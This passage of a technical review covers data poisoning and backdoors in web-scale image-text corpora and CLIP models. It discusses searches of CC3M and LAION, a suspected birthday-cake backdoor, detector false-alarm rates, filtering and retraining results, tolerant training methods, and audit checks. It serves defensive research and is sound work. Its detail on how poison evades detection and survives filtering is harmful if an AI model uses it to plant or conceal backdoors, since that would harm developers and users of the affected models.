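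## Searching real corpora for poison and reading the result

Researchers tested these detectors on poison they had planted themselves. In a real corpus, nobody knows in advance which examples, if any, are poisoned. The two main published searches of real image-text corpora found a domain full of advertisements, some placeholder images and a much-repeated image of a birthday cake, but no attack. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the searches could have detected an attack.

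### Looking for domains that changed hands

Carlini and colleagues looked for traces of the attack they had described, in which somebody buys a lapsed domain and replaces its images. Both the owner and the images of such a domain should have changed since the corpus appeared. The researchers took the date of the last purchase from whois, the public register of domain owners. To find changed images, they compared either cryptographic hashes, which reveal any change to a file, or CLIP vectors, which change little if a site has only resized or recompressed a picture.

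For CC3M, the researchers had the original images and checked every domain that hosted more than ten of them. When they compared images using CLIP vectors, only one domain met both conditions. A squatter had bought it and returned an advertisement for every image request. When they used hashes, two more domains met the conditions, but both were false alarms. Their registrations had lapsed for a while without a change of owner, and the sites had only re-encoded their images.

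By 2023, 1.8 million images in CC3M no longer matched their original hashes, so changed files alone were too common to be a useful sign of poisoning. Limiting the search to changed images on domains with a new purchase date left only three domains to investigate.

The squatter's advertisement is probably harmless to a model. It is paired with the captions of the many different images it replaced, so training pulls its vector in many directions and the model has no single wrong label to learn.

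LAION-400M was harder to search because LAION had kept only the CLIP vectors of the original images. Carlini and colleagues compared the vectors released in November 2021 with those of images they downloaded in April and August 2022, and counted an image as changed if the cosine similarity was below 0.99. By this measure, 175 million images had changed by April and 183 million by August, about 45% of the corpus. The changed images were spread over 4.2 million of the corpus's 5.6 million domains.

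These totals probably overstate how much the websites changed. If site owners had altered 175 million images by April, the next four months would likely have added far more than 8 million. Many of the apparent changes could come from small differences in how the two teams resized images before computing the vectors, because a cut-off of 0.99 allows very little variation.

The researchers couldn't investigate all 4.2 million domains by hand, so they examined a few thousand, including the 700 with the most changed images. Many still belonged to their original owners, were for sale or had redacted ownership records. None appeared malicious, and the researchers found no domain in LAION-400M that matched the pattern of an attack. But a redacted record doesn't rule out an attack, because an attacker could also redact their ownership details.

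### What that search could not find

The search covered only one way of poisoning a corpus. It could not find poison that was already on a website when the curators visited, because those images hadn't changed since. It would also miss poisoned images that a hacker or the site's existing owner swapped in later, because the domain never changed hands.

The searches could also miss poison on small domains. The CC3M search skipped domains with ten or fewer images, so an attacker could spread poison over many of them, and three poisoned pairs have been enough for targeted poisoning in that corpus. In LAION-400M, the changed domains averaged about 44 changed images each, and the 700 at the top of the list presumably had far more. A domain with 1,000 images, as many as each simulated attack on that corpus used, could easily have fallen outside the top 700.

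The LAION-400M search compared three versions of the corpus, so it would miss an image that somebody replaced in May 2022 and restored in July, even though anyone who downloaded the corpus in June would have received the poison. The search also does not cover domains bought after August 2022.

### Placeholders and birthday cakes in CC3M

Huang and colleagues searched for unusual images rather than suspicious owners. They trained a CLIP model on their 2.3 million pairs from CC3M without adding any poison. They then ranked the images with DAO, which gives high scores to images whose vectors are isolated, and inspected the top-ranked ones by hand. This search could in principle find poison that predates the crawl.

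Some of the top images were placeholders that read "this image is no longer available". The original picture was gone, but its URL still worked and the index still held the old caption. These pairs are useless for training, so a curator can delete them without loss.

The other find was a group of 798 similar pictures, about 0.03% of the pairs, with the identical caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon". These pictures count as isolated despite being so common because a random batch of 2,048 images contains on average only 0.7 other cakes from the group, so about half the time a cake picture has none of its near-copies in its batch.

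The cakes are a more plausible backdoor than the placeholders because they all have the same caption, so every pair pushes the model in the same direction. There are also well over 300 of them, the number of pairs that has been used to plant a patch backdoor in CC3M. However, the caption is true and there is no sign that anyone planted the pictures to mislead a model, so they don't count toward the poisoned share, even if they affect the trained model.

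### Is the cake really a backdoor?

Huang and colleagues tested this by trying to recover a trigger from the trained model. They adapted Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for a pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer whatever else the image shows. The altered image is

*x*′ = *m*Δ + (1 − *m*)*x*,

where *x* is the original image, Δ is the pattern, and the mask *m* determines how strongly the pattern covers each point, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (opaque). The procedure adjusts the pattern and the mask until the altered images match the cake caption, with a penalty that favours a small, smooth mask.

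The pattern the researchers recovered from their own model worked on 92.4% of ImageNet test images. The pattern they recovered from a public OpenCLIP ResNet-50 model, using the same procedure, worked on 98.9%. In the paper's main text, they present these results as confirmation that unintentional backdoors exist in web-scale datasets and possibly in popular models.

But an optimized pattern can sometimes fool a model that has no backdoor, which is called a universal adversarial attack. In their appendix, Huang and colleagues report a control in which they ran the same procedure twice with the caption "a photo of great white shark", which they had no reason to suspect was a backdoor target. The resulting patterns worked on 45.4% and 13.1% of the images. They argue that the procedure is therefore poor at creating such attacks and that the much higher rate for the cake is evidence of a real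 backdoor.

The control is too weak to establish this. A success rate of 45% is high for a class that nobody is known to have backdoored, since random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would succeed 0.1% of the time. The gap between the two runs also shows that the result depends heavily on the starting point, and the starting points were not comparable. The shark patterns began as random noise, while the cake pattern began as one of the birthday-cake pictures with the mask fully opaque, so every altered image was at first a picture of the cake. A model with no backdoor might well match such an image to a caption about a birthday cake, and might keep doing so as the mask shrinks, as long as the cake remains recognizable.

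The OpenCLIP result is also ambiguous, because that model was trained on CC12M, while the count of 798 cakes is for CC3M. CC12M may contain the same pictures, in which case the high success rate fits the backdoor explanation. Or the pattern may work on models that have never seen those pictures, which would count against that explanation.

A better control would be a model trained on the same CC3M pairs without the 798 cakes. If a pattern that starts from a cake picture still worked on about 90% of images, the repeated pairs could not be the cause. If it worked on far fewer, they probably would be. The experiment is feasible, since the team estimates that training a CC3M model takes about 100 GPU hours, but nobody appears to have published it. Until someone does, the cake is best described as a suspected unintentional backdoor.

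### Evidence of real attacks

No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have confirmed an attack on an image-text corpus. Carlini and colleagues knew of no such attack when they published their work on expired domains. Recent audits of CommonPool by Hong and colleagues looked for other problems, such as personal data and explicit content.

Vectra AI's *Data poisoning*, an overview from a security company, states that none of the analyst or survey sources it checked contains a figure for how often data poisoning happens. The page is not a systematic review, but the admission carries some weight because a company that sells protection has little reason to play down a threat. The overview also calls the threat "no longer theoretical", but neither of its supporting examples is an attack on an image-text corpus. One is malware in a model repository in May 2026, and the other is a study in which researchers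 themselves replaced 0.001% of a model's training text.

Images treated with Nightshade are the most likely poison in real corpora, because many artists have downloaded the tool and have a motive to use it. There appears to be no published count of such images in any corpus. Later downloads of LAION-5B can include treated images, even though its index came out in 2022 and the Nightshade paper appeared in 2023. If an artist replaces the pictures on her own site with treated versions at the same addresses, everyone who then downloads the corpus without checking hashes will get them. The search for domains with new owners would miss these images because the site's owner hasn't changed.

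Counting images treated with Nightshade would be difficult. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that standard classifiers, like people, still recognize what the treated pictures show. Poisoning the word "dog" can also affect what a trained model draws for related words such as "puppy" and "wolf". Nightshade might therefore be easier to notice when an image generator draws several related animals wrongly than by looking at the training images, though ordinary bad data could cause similar errors.

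The lack of confirmed attacks is weak evidence that there have been none. Few people have looked for backdoors, and attackers have no reason to announce them. A backdoor also typically leaves the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs intact.

### What a clean sample rules out

A curator can also draw pairs at random and inspect them by hand. If a share *p* of the corpus is poisoned, the chance that *n* random pairs contain no poison is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, which is roughly

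*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If 30,000 random pairs contain no poison, the upper limit on the poisoning rate is about 0.01%. Inspecting them at ten seconds per pair would take about 83 hours.

How much this rules out depends on the size of the corpus. A share of 0.01% is 300 pairs in a corpus of 3 million, but about 40,000 in LAION-400M and 585,000 in LAION-5B. Each simulated attack on LAION-400M used 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the corpus. To rule out that many with the same confidence, a curator would have to inspect about 1.2 million pairs, more than a year and a half of full-time work at the same speed. If success depends on the number of poisoned examples, as Souly and colleagues found for language models, a very large corpus could still contain enough of them for an attack to succeed, even when the upper limit on their share is low.

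By the same formula, the LAION-400M domain check could rule out little. Suppose the researchers examined 3,000 domains, 2,300 drawn at random and the 700 with the most changed images. Finding no poison among the 2,300 gives an upper limit of about 0.13%, or around 5,500 of the 4.2 million changed domains.

These limits assume that the inspector recognizes every poisoned pair in the sample. That is reasonable for a picture of a dog captioned "a teapot", but not for a Nightshade image or a small logo on a backpack. If the inspector would notice only one poisoned pair in ten, finding none in a sample of 30,000 gives an upper limit of about 0.1%, ten times higher than if the inspector would notice them all.

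A single poisoned pair in the sample would also leave the total very uncertain. In a corpus of 3 million pairs, the best estimate would be 100 poisoned pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 560. The pair would be more useful than the estimate, because the curator could search the whole corpus for others with the same image, pattern or caption.

### How many alarms are right

A detector directs the inspection to the most suspicious pairs, but most of its alarms will still be false if poison is rare. For *P* poisoned and *C* clean pairs, a detector with poison recall *R* and clean removal rate *F* gives these odds that a flagged pair is poisoned:

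odds = (*P* / *C*) × *R* / *F*.

In the tests by Li and colleagues, TraceGuard averaged 98.4% recall and removed 5.4% of clean pairs. At those rates, in a corpus of 3 million pairs with 300 poisoned, it would flag about 295 poisoned pairs and 162,000 clean ones, so about one flagged pair in 550 would be poisoned. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from corpora with much larger poisoned shares and may not hold at 0.01%.

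The table repeats the calculation with the clean removal rates that Huang and colleagues measured for DAO at 95% recall. All rows except the last use a ResNet-50 encoder.

| Detector and attack | Clean removal rate | Poisoned pairs flagged | Clean pairs flagged | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceGuard, average of 19 settings | 5.4% | 295 | 162,000 | 1 in 550 |
| DAO, targeted poisoning | 0.06% | 285 | 1,800 | 1 in 7 |
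| DAO, patch backdoor | 0.28% | 285 | 8,400 | 1 in 30 |
| DAO, patch with correct captions | 11.45% | 285 | 343,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| DAO, patch backdoor, ViT-B/16 | 30.33% | 285 | 910,000 | 1 in 3,200 |

DAO's rates for targeted poisoning and the first patch backdoor come from tests at a poisoned share of 0.01%, and the last two from tests at 0.07% and 0.1%. The rates are somewhat optimistic, because Huang and colleagues could use the poison labels to find the cut-off that gives exactly 95% recall, while a curator has no labels and has to guess. In the last row, using the plain distance to the *k*-th nearest neighbour instead of DAO would have flagged only 6.23% of the clean pairs.

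Even when only one alarm in 550 is correct, checking alarms is much more efficient than checking random pairs, of which one in 10,000 is poisoned. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned pair, a curator would need to check about 1,650 random alarms instead of 30,000 random pairs. But if all 1,650 alarms are false, the curator can conclude little without knowing the detector's recall for that attack. TraceGuard found no BadCLIP++ poison at any tested share between zero and 5%, so a curator could check every alarm it raised in a corpus poisoned with BadCLIP++ and find nothing.

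The total number of alarms doesn't help the curator detect poison either. In this example, the 300 poisoned pairs add about 280 alarms compared with a clean corpus of the same size, or 0.009% of all pairs. To notice this difference, the curator would have to know the clean removal rate to within about 0.01 percentage points, but TraceGuard's rate varied between 0% and 16.2% across the attack settings.

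Requiring two different signs of poisoning can reduce false alarms sharply, as it did in the search for bought domains. If the errors of TraceGuard and DAO were independent, about 450 clean pairs and about 280 poisoned ones in the patch example would set off both detectors, so more than a third of these alarms would be correct. In practice the errors will overlap, because both detectors tend to flag unusual images and mismatched captions. A domain's history is probably less related to what an image shows, so it is a better second check for flagged images that somebody may have replaced.

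A search can also correctly flag a pair that has an innocent explanation. Li and colleagues warn against taking a pair's removal as proof that its contributor meant harm. The squatter in CC3M had bought a domain and replaced its images, but apparently to show advertisements to visitors.

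## Deciding how much to remove and testing the result

A curator can delete suspicious pairs without finding out why they look suspicious, but still has to decide how many to delete. Deleting too few can leave an attack fully effective, while deleting too many wastes good data. Detection rates alone aren't enough to judge whether the amount was right, so someone has to train a model on the remaining pairs and try the attack on it.

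### Setting the amount

The simplest rule is to rank all pairs by a detector's score and delete a fixed percentage, such as the top 5%. The curator then knows in advance how much data will be lost, but the percentage does not depend on how much of the corpus is poisoned. If a fifth of the corpus is poisoned, deleting 5% of the pairs can remove at most a quarter of the poison.

A score cut-off deletes every pair above a certain value, however many there are. Huang and colleagues suggest setting it from the mean and standard deviation of the scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off three standard deviations above the mean would delete about 0.13% of the clean pairs, or about 3,000 of the 2.3 million CC3M pairs they used. The real number is probably higher, because many odd pictures in web corpora have high scores.

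TraceGuard instead infers from the corpus how much to remove, by looking for the point where its rankings stop agreeing. The curator doesn't have to guess the poisoned share, but the inferred amount can be badly wrong.

All these rules depend on the ranking. Almost any budget will remove the poisoned pairs if they have the highest scores, but no reasonable budget will remove them if they are spread throughout the ranking.

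### Retraining without the most isolated images

Huang and colleagues took nine poisoned versions of CC3M and deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores, which measure how isolated an image's vector is. They then trained ResNet-50 models from scratch on the rest. In further runs, they added a training objective that compares images with images and texts with texts, so that the model depends less on the image-text pairs.

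| Attack | Success, nothing removed | 10% removed | 10% removed, extra objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Patch, captions correct | 95.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Photo filter | 78.7% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| Slight warping of the image | 83.8% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Picture blended into the image | 75.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Periodic pattern | 67.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Three triggers, one target | 79.5% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
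| Three triggers, several targets | 74.7% | 15.0% | 0.2% |
| Targeted poisoning, no trigger | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Removal alone brought attack success below 1% in seven of the nine cases, and the extra objective dealt with the other two. Smaller budgets also worked. Removing 1% was enough for the patch and 5% for the other triggers, although the appendix recommends 5% to 10%.

The models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 16% to 17% before the removal and changed by at most one point. Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that CC3M contains many useless pairs. That is plausible, but their tables don't include a run with a random 10% removed, which might have lowered accuracy just as little. However, when they trained small classifiers on the image vectors, average accuracy over seven datasets fell from 57.3% to 54.2% in the case of three triggers with one target.

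The attack using the patch with correct captions failed every time, even though the filter must have left some of its poisoned pairs in the data. In the detection tests, catching 95% of this poison meant flagging 11.45% of the clean pairs, so removing 10% of the pairs should miss more than 5% of the roughly 1,600 poisoned ones, or at least 80.

### Letting the method choose

Li and colleagues retrained models after filtering with TraceGuard in all 19 of their attack settings. Attack success was at most 1% in 13 settings and at most 10% in 17. Two of those 17 are weak evidence that filtering helps, because the attack barely worked before it. Success rose from 0.02% to 1.66% for CorruptEncoder and from 4.4% to 6.8% for CBV, an attack on vision-language models. Excluding these two, TraceGuard reduced attack success to 10% or less in 15 of the remaining 17 settings.

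Li and colleagues also tested a fixed budget of 5% on five attacks, with one training run each. Attack success stayed between 59% and 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for the full TraceGuard method. These results are limited evidence against fixed budgets, because TraceGuard also removed exactly 5% of the corpus for two of the attacks, BadCLIP++ and MP-Nav. The budget was large enough in those cases, but the fixed rule removed the wrong pairs. Another test supports this reading, since attack success rose to 88% for BadCLIP++ and 96% for MP-Nav when they switched off TraceGuard's search for a sharp drop in the measured values.

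A fixed removal budget is too small when much of the corpus is poisoned. With 20% of the corpus poisoned by BadCLIP++, removing 5% left the attack success rate at 97.6%, while TraceGuard removed 20.07% and left it at 4.0%.

Knowing the right amount to remove isn't enough either. In a test of TokenSwap with half the corpus poisoned, Li and colleagues removed the top half of a ranking. This caught 50.8% of the poison, about what random deletion would catch, and left attack success at 20%. TraceGuard also removed half the corpus but caught 92% of the poison and left attack success at 4.4%. The result was reversed for Concept-Guided Backdoor with 20% of the corpus poisoned. Removing that share from the top of the ranking cut attack success to 0.01%, while TraceGuard's own choice left it at 90%.

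### Random removal and perfect removal

Attack success can fall even when a filter misses the poison, because a smaller corpus can weaken an attack by itself and training runs differ. Li and colleagues therefore trained models on two control corpora. They made one by deleting as many pairs as TraceGuard had, chosen at random, and the other by using the labels to delete exactly the poisoned pairs. The table gives average attack success over three training runs.

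| Pairs removed | Text-Guided Backdoor | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Random, same number as TraceGuard | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| TraceGuard's selection | 1.6% | 0.06% | 4.2% |
| Exactly the poisoned pairs | 1.3% | 0.06% | 5.6% |

TraceGuard's results are close to those of perfect removal, while random removal barely reduced BadCLIP++'s success rate. The attack still succeeded 5.6% of the time after perfect removal, presumably because a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label by mistake. The 4.2% success rate after filtering is therefore not evidence that a backdoor survived.

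Repeated runs matter as much as the controls. For Text-Guided Backdoor, attack success after random removal had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points, so a single run could make random deletion look like a defence. Attack success without any defence can also differ between experiments. VDC, which queries a vision-language model about each image, lowered the patch backdoor's success by 87.5 points, and TraceGuard lowered it by 37.5. These reductions can't be compared, because TraceGuard left at most 10% success and so started from at most 47.5%, while VDC must have started from at least 87.5%.

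The controls also help to explain losses in ordinary performance. After filtering with TraceGuard, models lost 18.8 points on their normal task in the Shadowcast setting and 14.2 in the MP-Nav setting. The filter had deleted some clean examples by mistake, but performance was no better, at 69.7% in both settings, when Li and colleagues deleted only the detected poison and kept every clean example. The poisoned examples had apparently also taught the model something useful for the normal task. Both settings use small fine-tuning datasets, and the same may not hold for a web corpus.

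### High recall and an undiminished attack

ToxicTextCLIP provides the clearest example of a filter that removes most of the poison without reducing attack success. The filter, TraceGuard, removed 91% of the poisoned pairs and 4% of the clean ones, but attack success went from 93.1% to 94.0%.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment with one training run per condition. The attack success rate on its undefended model was 81%, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those above.

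| Pairs removed | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 81.2% |
| Detected poison only | 79.0% |
| Detected poison and the clean pairs flagged with it | 91.7% |
| Random clean pairs, same number as TraceGuard | 94.4% |
| All poison | 1.6% |

Deleting the detected poison lowered attack success by only two points. Deleting the rest as well almost ended the attack, so the missed pairs had been enough to sustain it. The reported rates imply that this corpus contained between 900 and 1,000 poisoned pairs, of which detection missed about 80. Yao and colleagues, who designed the attack, needed only 35 pairs per target image in a corpus ten times as large.

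Attack success rose 13 points to 94% when only clean pairs were deleted. Chance probably accounts for much of the rise, because success against the undefended model differed by 12 points between the two experiments. Deleting clean pairs may have contributed, since it makes each poisoned pair a slightly larger share of the training data, but a loss of 4% seems too small to explain 13 points.

ToxicTextCLIP still worked with about 80 poisoned pairs left, but the patch attack with correct captions failed with at least as many. The same recall can therefore protect against one attack but not another, so reporting only recall doesn't show that a corpus is safe. Even one retraining run may not be enough to show that. With 92% of TokenSwap's poison removed, the attack succeeded 39% of the time in the main comparison and 6% in the control experiment.

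### Training that tolerates leftover poison

Changing the training procedure can reduce the effect of poisoned pairs that a filter misses. RoCLIP (2023) regularly replaces each image's caption with the one most similar to the image from a random pool of other captions. A picture of a dog with the planted caption "a teapot" would then usually be paired with a caption about another dog. SafeCLIP (2024) briefly trains a model and uses it to divide the corpus into safe and risky pairs. It then trains the model to match images with captions using only the safe pairs, and uses the risky ones to train the image and text encoders separately.

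Both methods have drawbacks. A borrowed caption is rarely as accurate as a good original, so the model might learn the Pomsky in the orange flowers as "a dog in a garden". SafeCLIP can set aside far too many clean pairs. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* that it puts more than 70% of them into the risky group when 0.5% of the corpus is poisoned.

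Their own method, OTCCLIP, also replaces captions but compares them in more detail. RoCLIP compares one vector for the whole image with one for the whole caption. OTCCLIP uses a vector for each patch of the image and each word or word fragment of the caption. It asks how cheaply the patches can be matched with the words:

cost = min over *T* of Σ *T*ᵤᵥ *C*ᵤᵥ,

where *C*ᵤᵥ is 1 minus the similarity of patch *u* and word *v*, and *T*ᵤᵥ is the weight that the matching assigns to the two. The weights have to use up every patch and every word. Computer scientists call this an optimal transport problem, because it has the same form as shipping goods from warehouses to shops at the lowest cost.

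Suppose an image has two patches, a dog and some grass, each with a weight of one half. The caption word "dog" has a cost of 0.2 when matched to the dog patch, and "grass" has a cost of 0.3 when matched to the grass patch. Either word has a cost of 0.8 with the wrong patch. The lowest total cost is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25. If every word in the teapot caption has a cost of at least 0.7 with either patch, the total for that caption is at least 0.7. OTCCLIP selects the lowest-cost caption from its pool of 10,000, and further terms in the loss align the patches and words of the new pair.

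Zhang and colleagues tested the three methods with ResNet-50 on a million pairs from CC3M.

| | Ordinary training | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | OTCCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 93.8% | 56.3% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Noise patch | 93.3% | 11.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Patch, captions correct | 71.0% | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Pattern blended into the image | 99.3% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.3% |
| Slight warping of the image | 97.4% | 26.3% | 3.4% | 0% |
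| ImageNet accuracy | 9.6% | 6.6% | 9.9% | 10.5% |

OTCCLIP did best on every attack and lost no accuracy, although all these models are weak. The success rates for targeted poisoning are multiples of 6.25%, which suggests that the test used 16 target images. With so few images, the true rate could be as high as about 17% even if no attack succeeded. The matching takes extra computing time, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge could limit its use on large corpora.

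The two older methods, RoCLIP and SafeCLIP, did worse when Huang and colleagues tested them on the poisoned CC3M. RoCLIP stopped the patch attack, but it cut ImageNet accuracy from 17.0% to 12.8% in that test, and the blended-picture attack still succeeded 51% of the time. SafeCLIP preserved accuracy, but the blended-picture attack succeeded 54% of the time. Targeted poisoning succeeded 100% of the time against both methods. Huang and colleagues chose a single target image, so the 100% apparently represents one misclassified picture and does not necessarily contradict the 6.3% for SafeCLIP.

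Li and colleagues found much larger losses with their 100,000-pair corpora. SafeCLIP reduced ordinary performance by more than 50 points in four of the six settings where they tried it. But against ToxicTextCLIP, where TraceGuard had failed, RoCLIP lowered the attack's success by 93 points and ordinary performance by 18. A tolerant training method can thus stop an attack that survives filtering. Among the combinations with good evidence, the one that loses the least ordinary performance is Huang and colleagues' filter followed by training with the extra objective. It left no attack with a success rate above 0.3% and kept ImageNet accuracy above 17%.

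### Checking a finished model

Researchers running an experiment know the trigger and can test it, but an auditor who receives a finished model doesn't know the trigger or the target, and may never see the training data.

In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a scan for this situation, AMDET, which looks for triggers in text. They noticed that when a prompt contains the trigger, a backdoored text encoder gives nearly the same vector to every word. The trigger draws the model's attention away from the other words, so their meaning disappears from the output.

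AMDET searches for an artificial word vector that has this effect. It inserts the vector at the start of 4,000 ordinary prompts and adjusts it until the vectors of all the words in a prompt become alike and the output moves away from both that of the unaltered prompt and that of a trusted model, such as OpenAI's original CLIP.

Such a vector can exist without any attack. Wang and colleagues found one in OpenAI's CLIP and consider it an inherent weakness of the model. AMDET tells a planted trigger from a natural one by changing the vector slightly in many directions and recording how the effect weakens. The loss forms a smooth bowl around a planted trigger but is irregular around a natural one.

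The test covered 1,800 backdoored text encoders and 1,800 clean ones. AMDET detected 89% of the backdoors, and 92% of its alarms were correct. Each scan took between five and six minutes on one consumer graphics card. The 92% figure depends on half the models being backdoored. For standard CLIP with a text target, the results imply that the scan flagged about 40 of 300 clean models. At that rate, if one model in 100 had a backdoor, about one alarm in 15 would be correct.

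AMDET has two serious limitations for checking a model trained on a web corpus. It doesn't look for image triggers, which most of the attacks on CLIP use. It also needs the trusted model and detected no backdoors without it. Wang and colleagues built their backdoors by fine-tuning existing encoders, so a clean original was always available. A model trained from scratch has no clean original, and the vectors of an unrelated model may be too different for a useful comparison.

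For image triggers, an auditor can try to recover a trigger from the model, as Huang and colleagues did with the birthday cake. The auditor has to run the search separately for each caption of interest. The search can also find a fairly effective pattern for a caption that nobody suspects, so the auditor needs results for many ordinary captions to judge whether a high value is unusual.

When a developer claims to have cleaned a model, auditors should also test it with several kinds of known trigger. *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2024) showed that two existing methods for repairing backdoored CLIP models depended on heavy distortion of the training images. The distortions resemble random noise, so they helped more against noise triggers than against stripes or a printed watermark. RoCLIP, one of the two methods, cut attack success from 99.4% to 1.5% with a blended noise trigger,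 but attack success was still 59.1% with a blended watermark.

Their own repair pushes the model's vectors away from their poisoned state while training on a small set of clean or generated pairs. It removed the blended noise trigger completely and cut the watermark's success rate to 18.1%, which is still a working backdoor. It also lowered accuracy by about four points. This repair is a fallback for models that are too expensive to retrain.

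### What an auditor should ask to see

The order below runs roughly from cheap records to expensive experiments. A gap near the top makes the later results hard to interpret.

1. **Origin of the images.** The version of the index, the download dates, and the number of images that failed or skipped the hash check.
2. **Counts at every step.** The number of pairs before and after each filter, with the name of the filter model and its cut-off. Percentages alone can hide a few hundred surviving pairs.
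3. **The removal rule.** Whether the curator used a percentage, a cut-off or an inferred amount, and whether they chose it before seeing the results. Ask what happens at 1%, 5% and 10%.
4. **A sample of the deleted pairs.** Somebody should have looked at it, and should be able to say which websites, languages and subjects lost the most.
5. **A test with planted poison.** The curator should have added a few hundred known poisoned pairs to a copy of this corpus and run the whole pipeline on it. The poison should include false captions, correct captions and a targeted attack. Ask for the number of planted pairs that survived as well as the recall.
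6. **Attack success after retraining.** This needs comparisons with no removal, random removal of the same size and removal of exactly the planted poison. Ask for at least three training runs of each and the number of test images.
7. **Ordinary performance in the same runs.** ImageNet accuracy is too narrow, so ask also for image search and for the tasks the model is meant to do.
8. **The training method.** If the developer relies on poison-tolerant training, ask for its results on leftover poison from this filter, and for its cost in accuracy and computing time.
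9. **Scans of the final model.** Ask which kinds of trigger the scan can find and how often it flags clean models. A scan for text triggers is no evidence about image triggers.
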